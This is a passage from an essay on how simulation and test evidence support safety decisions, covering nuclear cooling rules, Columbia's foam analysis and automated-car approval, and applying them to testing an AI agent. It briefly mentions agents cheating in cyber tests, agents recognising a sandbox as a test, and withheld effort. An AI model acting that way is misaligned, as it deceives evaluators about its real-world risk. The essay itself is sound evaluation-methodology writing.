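In July 2003 investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram block of foam at a wing panel at 237 metres per second. It made a hole about 40 centimetres across, as Warwick reported for the aviation magazine *Flight International*. The result surprised even the testers. The block hit with its flat side, whereas in an earlier test a corner had struck first and only cracked the panel. In the accident, the foam breached a panel rather than the tiles, so the accident doesn't show whether Crater's figure for the tiles was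 right. The board nevertheless found Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for assessing debris damage, according to the list of findings Spaceflight Now published.

The engineers agreed that they needed a picture of the wing to reduce the uncertainty. The board counted three requests for one during the flight, but no one took the picture. A measurement of the actual wing would have been better evidence than any argument about whether Crater was conservative.

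NASA issued a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008. Under it, analysts rate a simulation's credibility on eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data and the history of its use. They also have to warn decision-makers explicitly if they have used a model outside its limits of operation. Managers who read such a warning would have found it harder to treat Crater's extrapolation as a routine result, although the warning would not have corrected the prediction.

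### From a sandbox to a bank

The developer of the bank's agent may have to extrapolate in several ways at once. It tests the agent on fake tools and wants to know what it will do with real ones. Any records of real use come from earlier, weaker agents. The test jobs may last a few minutes, while the bank wants an agent that works for days.

Much of the nuclear procedure would carry over. The developer can ask experts what might affect whether an agent deletes backups, then rank the answers. The answers might include how full the disk is, how valuable the files look, and whether an employee is available to answer questions. The developer can then change one of these conditions at a time and count the deletions, in place of separate-effects tests. A complete clean-up job on a fake network would serve as the integral test. The developer can also write down its predictions before each test.

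But language models have no equivalent of N, the group the car's engineers used to work out that they should halve the delay. The engineers derived N from a formula that holds for cars of both sizes. Reactor engineers derive many of their groups from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which holds in any vessel. No accepted theory of language models specifies what a sandbox and a bank must have in common for an agent to behave the same way in both.

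The "scaling laws" for language models describe a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power. Developers can use such curves to forecast a larger model's loss, but two models with the same loss could still treat a bank's backups very differently, for instance because their developers trained them differently afterwards.

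### Measured trends and graded realism

A developer could reply that reactor engineers don't have exact laws for everything either. OECD/NEA acknowledges that the engineers' programs contain many empirical formulas, which hold only in a limited range, and that engineers base some of their dimensionless groups on them. Regulators accept the programs partly because engineers have tested them at several sizes. AI developers could similarly measure behaviour across a series of models, and in environments that range from crude to almost real. If the trend is steady, they could extend it to the next case.

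This reply is partly right. A trend over several models is better evidence than a result from one, and a developer that correctly predicts the next result has a reason to trust the trend a little further. Predictions are less reliable when the trend is extended far beyond the models tested. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues examined 11 tasks on which larger language models had done worse than smaller ones. When they tested still larger models, performance improved on six of the tasks. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend on those six would have predicted the wrong direction, as engineers with only small rigs would have done for TRAC. For some behaviour, such as the cheating in AISI's cyber tests, there may be no trend to extend.

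Results from short jobs also may not hold for longer ones. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful deletion at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5% in a job of 50 steps and 63% in a job of 1,000. This calculation assumes that the rate per step stays constant, but an agent that has run for days may have forgotten an instruction, or may have learned from an early mistake to be more careful. The developer can test whether the rate changes by measuring it in jobs of 50, 100 and 200 steps, then predicting the rate at 400 before running that test. A correct prediction would support relying on the agent in jobs somewhat longer than 400 steps, but it would be weak evidence about jobs of 10,000.

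A more basic problem with grading tests by realism is that realism has no unit. Engineers know that LOFT had a sixtieth of a plant's volume, so they can place it on a scale that ends at the full-size plant. Suppose an agent deletes files in 0.5% of jobs on a crude fake server, 1% on a detailed one and 2% on a copy of the bank's own system. The developer can't tell whether the rate on the real system will be 2%, 4% or 20%, because nobody knows how much the copy differs from the real system in the respects that affect the agent. Even if the rate were the same on all three test servers, it could be different on the real system, because the agent might respond to some cue that the test servers share and the real system lacks.

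The developer can do more by reducing how far it has to extrapolate. It could make one part of the test fully real, as in UPTF. The agent might work on the bank's actual server with its actual tools, while a second copy of the backups is kept on a machine the agent can't reach. A deletion would then do little harm, and little extrapolation from simulated to real tools would remain. The bank could begin with short jobs and extend them only as far as the results justify.

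A developer can also extrapolate the sandbox's error instead of the agent's behaviour. OECD/NEA describes a similar method for nuclear plants, in which engineers must show, from tests at several scales, that a program's error doesn't depend on scale before they may assume a similar error for the plant. Suppose three earlier agents wrongly deleted minor files in 0.5%, 0.8% and 0.6% of sandbox jobs, and in 1%, 1.7% and 1.2% of real ones. The real rate was about twice the sandbox rate for each agent, so if a new agent has a sandbox rate of 0.4%, the developer might predict a real rate of 0.8%. This assumes that the new agent reacts to the sandbox as the old ones did. If it is the first that can tell the sandbox from a real bank, the factor of two no longer applies, even though it held for all three earlier agents.

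## Uncertainty and safety margin: how nuclear rules turn a calculation into a pass or a fail

To decide whether to use a new agent that is predicted to delete files in 0.8% of real jobs, the bank also has to know how far off the prediction might be and what rate it is willing to accept. The safety margin is the gap between the predicted result and the limit, after allowing for the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose the braking car is predicted to stop in 22 metres, give or take 5, and a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead. The car might need 27 metres, so the margin is 3 metres and the car passes. If the uncertainty were 9 metres, the car would fail because it might need 31 metres.

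The NRC's plan for reviewers applies this test to reactor calculations and requires the combined uncertainty to be smaller than the design margin. The emergency cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46, sets the limits.

### What a plant has to show

Operators must calculate enough pipe breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be confident that they have found the worst one. The largest is a complete break of the biggest pipe in the cooling system. For each break, the Code of Federal Regulations sets five criteria:

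| What engineers calculate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding at its worst point | 17% of the cladding's thickness |
| Hydrogen from the reaction of cladding with water or steam | 1% of what the reaction would produce if it consumed all the cladding around the fuel |
| Shape of the core | Water must still be able to cool it |
| Long-term cooling | The core must stay at an acceptably low temperature for as long as its radioactivity requires |

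The first two limits keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Hot zirconium reacts with steam and turns into oxide, and cladding with too much oxide can shatter when the emergency water reaches it.

Researchers have since found that cladding can become brittle in ways the limits don't cover. For example, it absorbs hydrogen during normal operation and may then fail with less than 17% oxidation. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria for this reason, and McCree (2016), in *Draft Final Rule*, asked the commissioners to approve a final version. The commissioners never put it into force, and the NRC last amended the rule in 2007. So a plant's margin depends on an uncertain limit, and a better simulation of the accident can't reduce that uncertainty.

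### Two ways to calculate the same accident

The limits apply to calculated values, so whether a plant passes depends partly on how its engineers do the calculation. From 1974 they had to follow Appendix K, a list of required and acceptable features designed to make the result pessimistic. Engineers assume the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, unless they can justify a smaller allowance for measurement error. They add 20% to a 1971 estimate of the heat that radioactive decay produces after shutdown. In many cases they must also assume that emergency water entering the vessel early in the accident is lost through the break. In return, they don't have to estimate the program's uncertainty.

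By the 1980s, research had shown that these calculations gave much higher temperatures than a real accident probably would. Physicists had measured decay heat more precisely, which made the extra 20% hard to justify. In tests at LOFT, water cooled parts of the fuel again within seconds of the simulated break, at a stage when Appendix K doesn't let engineers count on efficient boiling. (Specialists argued about how much the temperature sensors on the outside of the rods had helped.)

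Since 1988, the NRC has allowed engineers to use realistic, or best-estimate, calculations if they estimate the uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. The rule gives no number, but the NRC accepts 95% in its guidance.

For the braking car, an equivalent of Appendix K might prescribe a delay of one second and a grip of 0.5. From 50 km/h, the formula gives 33.6 metres, and the car fails. Engineers using the best-estimate method instead study real cars and find delays between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds and grips between 0.55 and 0.75. If every value in those ranges is equally likely, 95% of stops are shorter than about 26 metres, and the car passes.

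Each method leaves something unknown. Nobody can tell from the 33.6 metres how much margin the car has, because that figure doesn't predict any real stop. Prescribed pessimistic assumptions can also distort a design, because engineers end up protecting the plant against an artificial accident. But they may cover errors nobody knows about. If the formula leaves out an effect that adds four metres to every stop, the prescribed calculation is still high enough.

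The best-estimate result shows the margin but depends on the ranges the engineers chose, and a reader can't see those choices from the final number. An operator may also use the newly visible margin to run the reactor at higher power. This can be reasonable, but it leaves less margin to absorb an unknown error.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Because engineers can't run a slow reactor program for every combination of inputs, many use a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941 for quality control in factories.

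They give each uncertain input a range of values and state how likely each value is. For every run, the computer draws all the inputs at random, and the program calculates the peak cladding temperature. Let q be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The engineers don't know q, but they do know that a random run has a 95% chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below q is 0.95ⁿ. In every other case, at least one run is at or above q, and so the highest result is an upper bound for q. The chance of getting such a bound is therefore

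1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 58 runs, the probability that the highest result exceeds the 95th percentile is 0.949, and with 59 it is 0.951. So 59 is the smallest number of runs whose highest result bounds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Engineers call this the 95/95 criterion. The first 95 is the percentage of possible results below the bound, and the second is the confidence that chance didn't make the bound too low.

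The formula works for any number of uncertain inputs and any shape of distribution, but its answer is rough and usually somewhat pessimistic. For the braking car, the highest of 59 runs is typically about 27 metres, compared with a true 95th percentile of about 26. Engineers who want a steadier bound can do 93 runs and use the second-highest result.

Analysts have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they run three batches of 59 and report the batch with the lowest maximum, their confidence drops to 0.951³, or about 86%. They also can't discard a run because its result looks too high, unless the program failed for a reason unrelated to the temperature.

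### What 59 runs can't reveal

The q in the formula is the 95th percentile of the program's results, which may differ from the 95th percentile of real accidents. If the braking formula leaves out four metres, all 59 results are four metres too short. The highest is 27 metres when it should be 31, so a car that passed with a margin of 3 metres would hit the pedestrian in some stops. Another thousand runs would estimate q more precisely but would not correct this error.

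Engineers can include known errors in the calculation. If a heat-transfer formula was off by up to 20% in separate-effects tests, they can multiply its output by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 in each run. This widens the spread of results and raises the bound. The method doesn't account for an effect that nobody has thought of, or for an error that grows outside the tested range. The older fuel programs that left out the loss of conductivity in used fuel would have had the same fault in every run.

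A 95/95 result also allows up to 5% of the calculated accidents to exceed the limit. This is acceptable partly because the 5% applies only after a pipe has broken, which is rare. If such a break happens less than once in 100,000 years of operation, a 5% chance of exceeding the limit amounts to less than once in two million years.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The emergency-cooling limits had not changed by July 2026, when the NRC proposed an optional alternative called 10 CFR 50.46a. It would divide pipe breaks into those above and below a "transition break size". In pressurised-water reactors, the common type, this is roughly the size of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop. The loop's pipes are about 30 inches (76 centimetres) across.

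Calculations for smaller breaks would still have to meet the 95% standard. For larger ones, the NRC would accept a realistic calculation with no allowance for uncertainty, and operators could assume power from the outside grid was still available. The 2,200 °F and oxidation limits would remain in 10 CFR 50.46, but under the alternative they would be in guidance instead, where an applicant could more easily argue for different values.

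A calculation with no allowance for uncertainty is about as likely to be too low as too high. A plant that just passes could therefore have roughly an even chance of exceeding the limit if a large pipe broke. The NRC's defence is that such breaks should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. Operators would still have to show that the plant could cope with them.

This moves much of the burden of proof from the cooling calculation to the estimate of how often pipes break. That estimate is based largely on the judgment of an expert panel from about 20 years ago. The NRC has since checked it against newer operating experience and simulations of cracked pipes, and concluded it is still conservative. But the estimate assumes operators keep inspecting the pipes as they did then. The NRC says the effect of longer gaps between inspections is unknown, so the proposal requires operators to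 inspect a sample of welds in the largest pipes.

The proposal isn't yet law. The NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A second package followed in September, but the changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) don't include emergency cooling. The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the president's order lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, as *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported in October.

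### What a clean test of an AI agent proves

The same arithmetic applies when a test has only two outcomes. Suppose the bank's agent completes n independent jobs in the sandbox without deleting a backup. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer looks for the highest p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

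The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The resulting figure is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million jobs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

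The first row repeats Wilks's 59 runs. A 5% failure rate was tolerable for the reactor because it applied only when a pipe broke, which almost never happens, but the agent may do a clean-up job every night. If it did, and failed 2% of the time, it would delete the backups about seven times a year.

Very rare failures matter when an AI system has many users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of including such a case, so the developer will probably see none. If users then have 100 million conversations, about ten of them will contain dangerous instructions.

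### Dependent runs and imperfect graders

The 3/n bound assumes independent runs. A developer could reach 150 runs by writing 15 different jobs and running each one ten times. If the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the job, the developer has only 15 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 2% to 18%.

Usually the repeats add something. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as

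n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of repeats per job and ρ measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 150 runs are worth about 27, and the bound is roughly 10%. A clean test gives the developer no way to estimate ρ, because every run had the same outcome. The developer has to take ρ from another behaviour that does vary, or spend its budget on new jobs instead of repeats.

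A grader that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it detects only half of all deletions, 150 runs that it marks clean support a bound of 4% instead of 2%. The developer can use scripted agents to measure how often the grader misses deletions, but that measurement has statistical uncertainty too. A grader that catches all 20 scripted deletions might still have a miss rate of up to 14%. Allowing for this raises the bound to about 2.3%, and confidence in the combined result may be as low as 90%, because either estimate could be wrong. The calculation also assumes that real deletions are as easy to spot as scripted ones.

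### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the agent came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful response, even when a single attempt would almost certainly produce a harmless one. Most prompts have a tiny probability, but a few have a much higher one. The researchers measured how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts, then extrapolated to larger sets of prompts. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

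Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. The method works if the largest floods have the same causes as the large ones, but engineers can't use a record of rainfall floods to predict a flood caused by a dam failure. Similarly, the forecast for a language model can fail if real users write a kind of prompt that is missing from the test.

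In their 2025 conference paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested another approach, importance sampling. Researchers choose inputs likely to cause the failure, then correct for how rare those inputs are. Suppose only one clean-up job in 10,000 involves a full disk, and the agent deletes the backups in 1% of those jobs. Full disks then account for one deletion per million jobs. The developer can estimate this rate with a few thousand tests on full disks, whereas ordinary sampling would take millions of jobs.

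In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But the models were small, and the researchers had an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the jobs that bank employees will give an agent. If the developer is wrong by a factor of ten about how often disks are full, the estimate will be too. The estimate also leaves out every cause of failure that the developer didn't search for.

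### Would an Appendix K work for AI?

A developer that can't estimate a rare failure rate might try to bound it with pessimistic tests. It could switch off the safeguards, give the agent more permissions than it needs, hire people to trick it, and count every doubtful record as a failure. If the agent deleted the backups in 1% of these runs, the developer would claim that the rate in ordinary use is below 1%.

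This claim requires the harsher conditions to make failure more likely. Reactor engineers usually know which direction is harsher. More decay heat, for example, makes the fuel hotter. But an assumption can be pessimistic for one question and optimistic for another. Assuming high pressure in the containment building is pessimistic when engineers ask whether the building will hold, but optimistic when they calculate core cooling, because the pressure helps water refill the core. Appendix K therefore requires them not to overestimate that pressure in the cooling calculation.

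For tests of ability, it is fairly clear which direction is conservative. An agent that can't break into a server with extra tools, plenty of time and expert help is unlikely to manage it without them. The approach is therefore well suited to safety cases based on inability, provided the testers got the agent's best effort.

This is less clear for tests of behaviour. An agent may refuse when a stranger tells it to wipe the backups, because the request is obviously harmful, but delete them during a routine job because someone gave the folder a misleading name. An adversarial test could then show no failures even if the failure rate in ordinary use was 2%. Switching off a safeguard during a test can also make the agent look safer than it is in ordinary use. If the agent is told that an employee checks every deletion, it may propose risky ones and rely on the employee to catch mistakes. It may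 be more careful when the check is switched off.

The developer can test whether harsh conditions increase common mistakes, such as minor deletions, by giving several agents the same jobs under ordinary and harsh conditions. If every agent makes more minor deletions under harsh conditions, that is some reason to expect that harsh conditions also make agents more likely to delete backups. If even one agent makes more minor deletions under ordinary conditions, the harsh test is not a reliable upper bound.

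For the backups, the developer can pessimistically assume that the agent will delete everything it has permission to delete, then calculate what the bank would lose. This doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. If the bank keeps a second copy out of the agent's reach, the loss might be a few hours of work. The safety case then depends on whether that copy is complete and isolated from the agent, which engineers can check on the bank's own servers.

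## Coverage of situations: what automated-driving rules ask of virtual tests

Engineers who model a reactor accident look for the pipe break that heats the fuel most, but nobody can name the worst situation for an automated car. A child may run out from behind a van, a lorry may drop a ladder, low sun may hide a red light, and two of these may happen at once. A manufacturer can test only some of these situations. Coverage is the degree to which its tests represent the situations the car will meet on the road.

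### How far a car would have to drive

The simplest way to cover real situations is to drive until they occur. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the automated cars had no fatal crash at all, the 3/n rule gives the distance:

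3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

That is about 440 million kilometres. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Cars only as safe as human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so they would almost certainly fail the test. To measure their death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

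Fleets are now much larger. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 96 million miles without anyone at the wheel by June 2025. A company of that size can drive RAND's 275 million miles in a few years, but by then its cars are already carrying passengers, so the result comes too late to inform the decision to release them. The company also keeps changing the software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

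Most of those miles are also uneventful. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) says that ordinary driving on public roads is necessary but covers rare, complex incidents poorly. Engineers can simulate a child running out from behind a van ten thousand times in an afternoon, but they then have to show that they simulated the right situations and that the toolchain reproduces them well enough.

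### Coverage of what?

A manufacturer starts by describing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself. For a shuttle, this might be a few streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. Engineers then divide the ODD into scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or another car cutting in, and vary the details of each.

Eight conditions, such as the car's speed, the light and the state of the road, with five settings each, give 390,625 combinations (5⁸). With 40 well-chosen tests, a manufacturer can include every possible pair of settings and truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs, but those tests include less than a third of the possible combinations of three settings. They may well miss a failure that occurs only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the pedestrian wears dark clothes. A coverage percentage therefore means little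 unless the manufacturer explains what it counted.

Scenarios also differ in how much they matter. The crash rate is a sum over all situations:

crash rate = f₁·p₁ + f₂·p₂ + … + fᵤ·pᵤ

Here f is how often a situation arises per kilometre, p is the chance that it ends in a crash, and the last term covers crashes in situations missing from the list. Simulation can estimate p for the listed situations, and records of real traffic can supply f. Neither supplies the last term, which may be the largest. Suppose other cars cut in once every 1,000 kilometres and one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, which makes one crash per billion kilometres. If unlisted situations arise only once per million kilometres but 1% of them end in a crash, they cause ten times as many crashes as cut-ins do.

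### The UN rules of June 2026

WP.29 adopted two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) is a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to do so a month after the vote.

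An older UN rule, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows what the new texts moved away from. Under that rule, a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided the time left before a collision is more than

v / (2·6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the braking formula divided by the speed, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the other vehicle is 40 km/h slower, the car has to cope with any cut-in that leaves it more than 1.28 seconds. An authority can test this on a track, and the car passes or fails.

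No one could write such a formula for every situation in a city. According to committee minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer must show that its car meets the standard of a competent and careful human driver. To do so, it needs an audited safety management system that covers how it finds and handles hazards, from the first design to the last car on the road. It also submits a safety case, supported by virtual tests, track tests and drives on real roads.

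Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes through the paragraphs on coverage. The manufacturer has to describe how it found its scenarios and cover three types:

- **nominal** situations, meaning normal driving;
- **critical** ones, in which the car must act promptly to avoid or soften a crash;
- **failures**, such as a broken sensor.

The manufacturer has to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which it judges coverage, including at the edges of the operational design domain. Assessors then look at the virtual, track and road results together, so evidence from one can fill a gap in another. Under an annex, manufacturers can measure coverage by the scenarios they put into the tests and by the driving skills the car demonstrated.

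Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates its case when it writes that miles driven are not evidence. Under the paragraphs it quotes, road tests are one of the three sources of evidence, but a safety case cannot rest on mileage alone.

### What the manufacturer must show about its toolchain

The rules for judging whether a simulation is realistic use most of the concepts from medicine and nuclear power. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by rFpro, a company that sells driving simulators, lists what the draft GTR required. The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, lists further items. The table applies both lists to the braking car.

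| Item | Found in | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and limitations | Draft GTR | The formula is for dry roads, up to 50 km/h |
| Assumptions | Draft GTR | Grip stays constant during a stop |
| Sources of uncertainty | Draft GTR | Grip may lie anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Numerical error | Draft GTR | About 18 centimetres with the finest time step |
| Explanation of differences between simulated and real results | Draft GTR | Why did the car need four more metres at 80 km/h? |
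| Version control | EU | Which version of the program produced the 22 metres? |
| Origin and quality of the data | EU | Who measured the grip, on which track and with which tyres? |
| Sensitivity analysis | EU | Does the result depend more on the grip or on the delay? |
| Validation of the parts and the whole | EU | Check the brakes separately, then a complete stop |

The last item is difficult because a car has to detect its surroundings before it can react to them. Engineers can simulate the light and laser pulses that reach the sensors, or they can bypass the sensors and give the driving software a list of objects. The University of York's guidance on testing includes the second method, which it describes as simulating decisions from an abstract representation of the situation. This method is fast and tests the car's decisions well. But because the software is given the position of every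 pedestrian, these tests don't cover failures to detect one, however many are run.

A standard for assessing virtual test environments from ISO, the international standards body, has reached the final-draft stage. It excludes the validation of individual sensor and vehicle models, so a manufacturer that meets it will still need separate evidence that, for example, its simulated camera produces the same images a real one would.

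### What the authority checks

The authority can check the manufacturer's results. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, explains that the authority may ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests. The authority also runs its own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests choosing these tests according to the car's features, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be virtual if they stay within what the toolchain can do.

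If the authority runs a virtual confirmatory test in the manufacturer's own toolchain, the test can catch a badly chosen set of scenarios but not an error in the toolchain. Similarly, NRC staff can miss an error when they use the same program as a reactor company. The authority would learn more about the toolchain from a few stops on a track than from another thousand virtual ones.

The rules are weakest on how much coverage is enough. Foretellix quotes the standard as "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", and the manufacturer proposes the measure and the target. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) describes another Commission proposal for the guidance, which encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for sample size. This flexibility is defensible because a valet-parking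 system and a city taxi need very different tests. But it also means that two manufacturers could report 95% coverage and mean different things by it, so an assessor needs enough experience to notice the difference.

In April, SAE, the engineers' association, proposed wording that would let an authority name missing scenarios and request evidence on them. GlobalAutoRegs' summary covers this proposal, not the adopted text. In October, after the vote, the UK reported that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29's experts expect at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

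### Europe and the United States

The EU already had binding rules in a 2022 regulation, which lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence for approval if they pass the credibility assessment. At first, it covered only vehicles built in small series. The regulation is more specific than the UN rules. An annex lists the minimum traffic scenarios, such as lane changes and turns at junctions, and the regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure.

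By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that target. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times RAND's figure. No manufacturer could do this before approval, so it has to calculate the rate by combining simulated failure rates with estimates of how often each situation arises. If it leaves out a situation, the calculated rate will be too low, and no one could tell from the rate itself.

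The United States has no approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start a process for adopting the regulation, or to give notice if it finds that it can't.

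NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods, and is taking comments until July 2027. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the agency's general direction as regulatory relief. A European authority examines a manufacturer's simulations before it approves a car, whereas NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls once the car is on the road. Some states, including California, require their own permits.

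### The same scenario in simulation and on a track

The most direct check on a driving simulation is to run the same scenario with a real car. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this at a test site in California. They simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of an automated car, used a program to search for dangerous variations, and repeated selected safe and dangerous cases on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

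On the track, 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe. Whether this is good enough depends on how the simulation is used. If engineers use it to find cases worth testing with a real car, false alarms only waste some track time. If it replaces track tests, the important figure is the 6.7% of runs judged safe in simulation that were unsafe on the track.

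The researchers did only a couple of dozen track runs, with one car and one type of scenario, so neither percentage applies to other toolchains. They also compared whether the car stayed safe, which is easier to match than distance. A car that stops 10 metres short of the dummy in simulation and 50 centimetres short on the track is safe both times, even though it has almost no safety margin on the track.

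Some engineers want to run approval tests for driver-assistance systems entirely in simulation. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares simulated results with vehicle tests for this purpose. Assistance systems suit this approach because regulations prescribe the tests, so engineers can validate the simulation against almost exactly the tests it would replace. This is harder for an automated city taxi, which will meet many situations that no one has run on a track.

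### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

In 2021 John Scanlon, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo asked what would have happened in real fatal crashes if their software had been driving. They used police and other records to reconstruct 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in the part of Arizona where Waymo's taxis operated. They then replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car.

In 52 simulations, the automated car replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, it replaced the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8%, mostly crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged.

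The perfect score is less impressive than the 82%. A car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid most crashes caused by speeding and running red lights, and a simulation needs little accuracy to show this. The responder's role is a better test because the outcome depends on when the car notices the danger and how hard it can brake.

In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues used a smaller set of the crashes to simulate an ideal human driver who is sober and always watching the road. This driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and the Waymo car avoided 75%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from constant attention, and the two differed by a few crashes at most.

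The set also contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include a crash that only an automated car would cause, such as one that starts when the car brakes hard for a plastic bag. A more accurate simulation wouldn't solve this coverage problem.

### Crash rates on public roads

Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's real crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. By June 2025, when the total had reached 96 million miles, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

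The figures for human drivers are the less certain part of these comparisons, because drivers don't report every minor crash to the police and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. Waymo's own staff also did the analysis. A study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re doesn't rely on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Both sources of data therefore show a large reduction in injuries.

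The road record doesn't confirm the simulations, even though 82% and 91% are both high, because the two figures measure different things. The simulation estimated how often the car would escape once it was in a situation that had killed someone. The road record shows how often the car crashes per mile, which also depends on how often it gets into such situations. It includes any crashes that only an automated car would have. The software had also changed in the meantime, and the taxis were driving in more cities.

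The road record also contains too few deaths to show whether the simulated forecast for fatal crashes was right. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about one death in 96 million miles. Waymo's cars would have about a 35% chance of driving that far without one even if they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The road record is good evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries, and it is consistent with the simulations, but it doesn't validate them.

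Waymo had already mixed the two kinds of evidence in 2020, when it reported 47 contacts between its cars and other road users or objects over about 6.1 million miles, driven mostly with a safety driver on board. Eighteen of these contacts happened, and the other 29 were simulated by modeling what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Nobody can check those 29 because the driver took over before the predicted contact could happen.

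A real test of the forecasts would use a frozen version of the software. Before opening in a new city, the company would use simulation to predict how often its cars will brake hard or be hit from behind there, and publish the predictions. These events are common enough to count within months. Correct predictions would support using the toolchain for ordinary conflicts, but the company would still have to argue that it works for fatal ones.

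### Situations nobody listed

Critics of scenario testing object that engineers can list only the situations they have thought of. York's guidance largely agrees. It says simulation is suitable for showing that a car copes with known triggers of dangerous behaviour but less suitable for unknown ones, and concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

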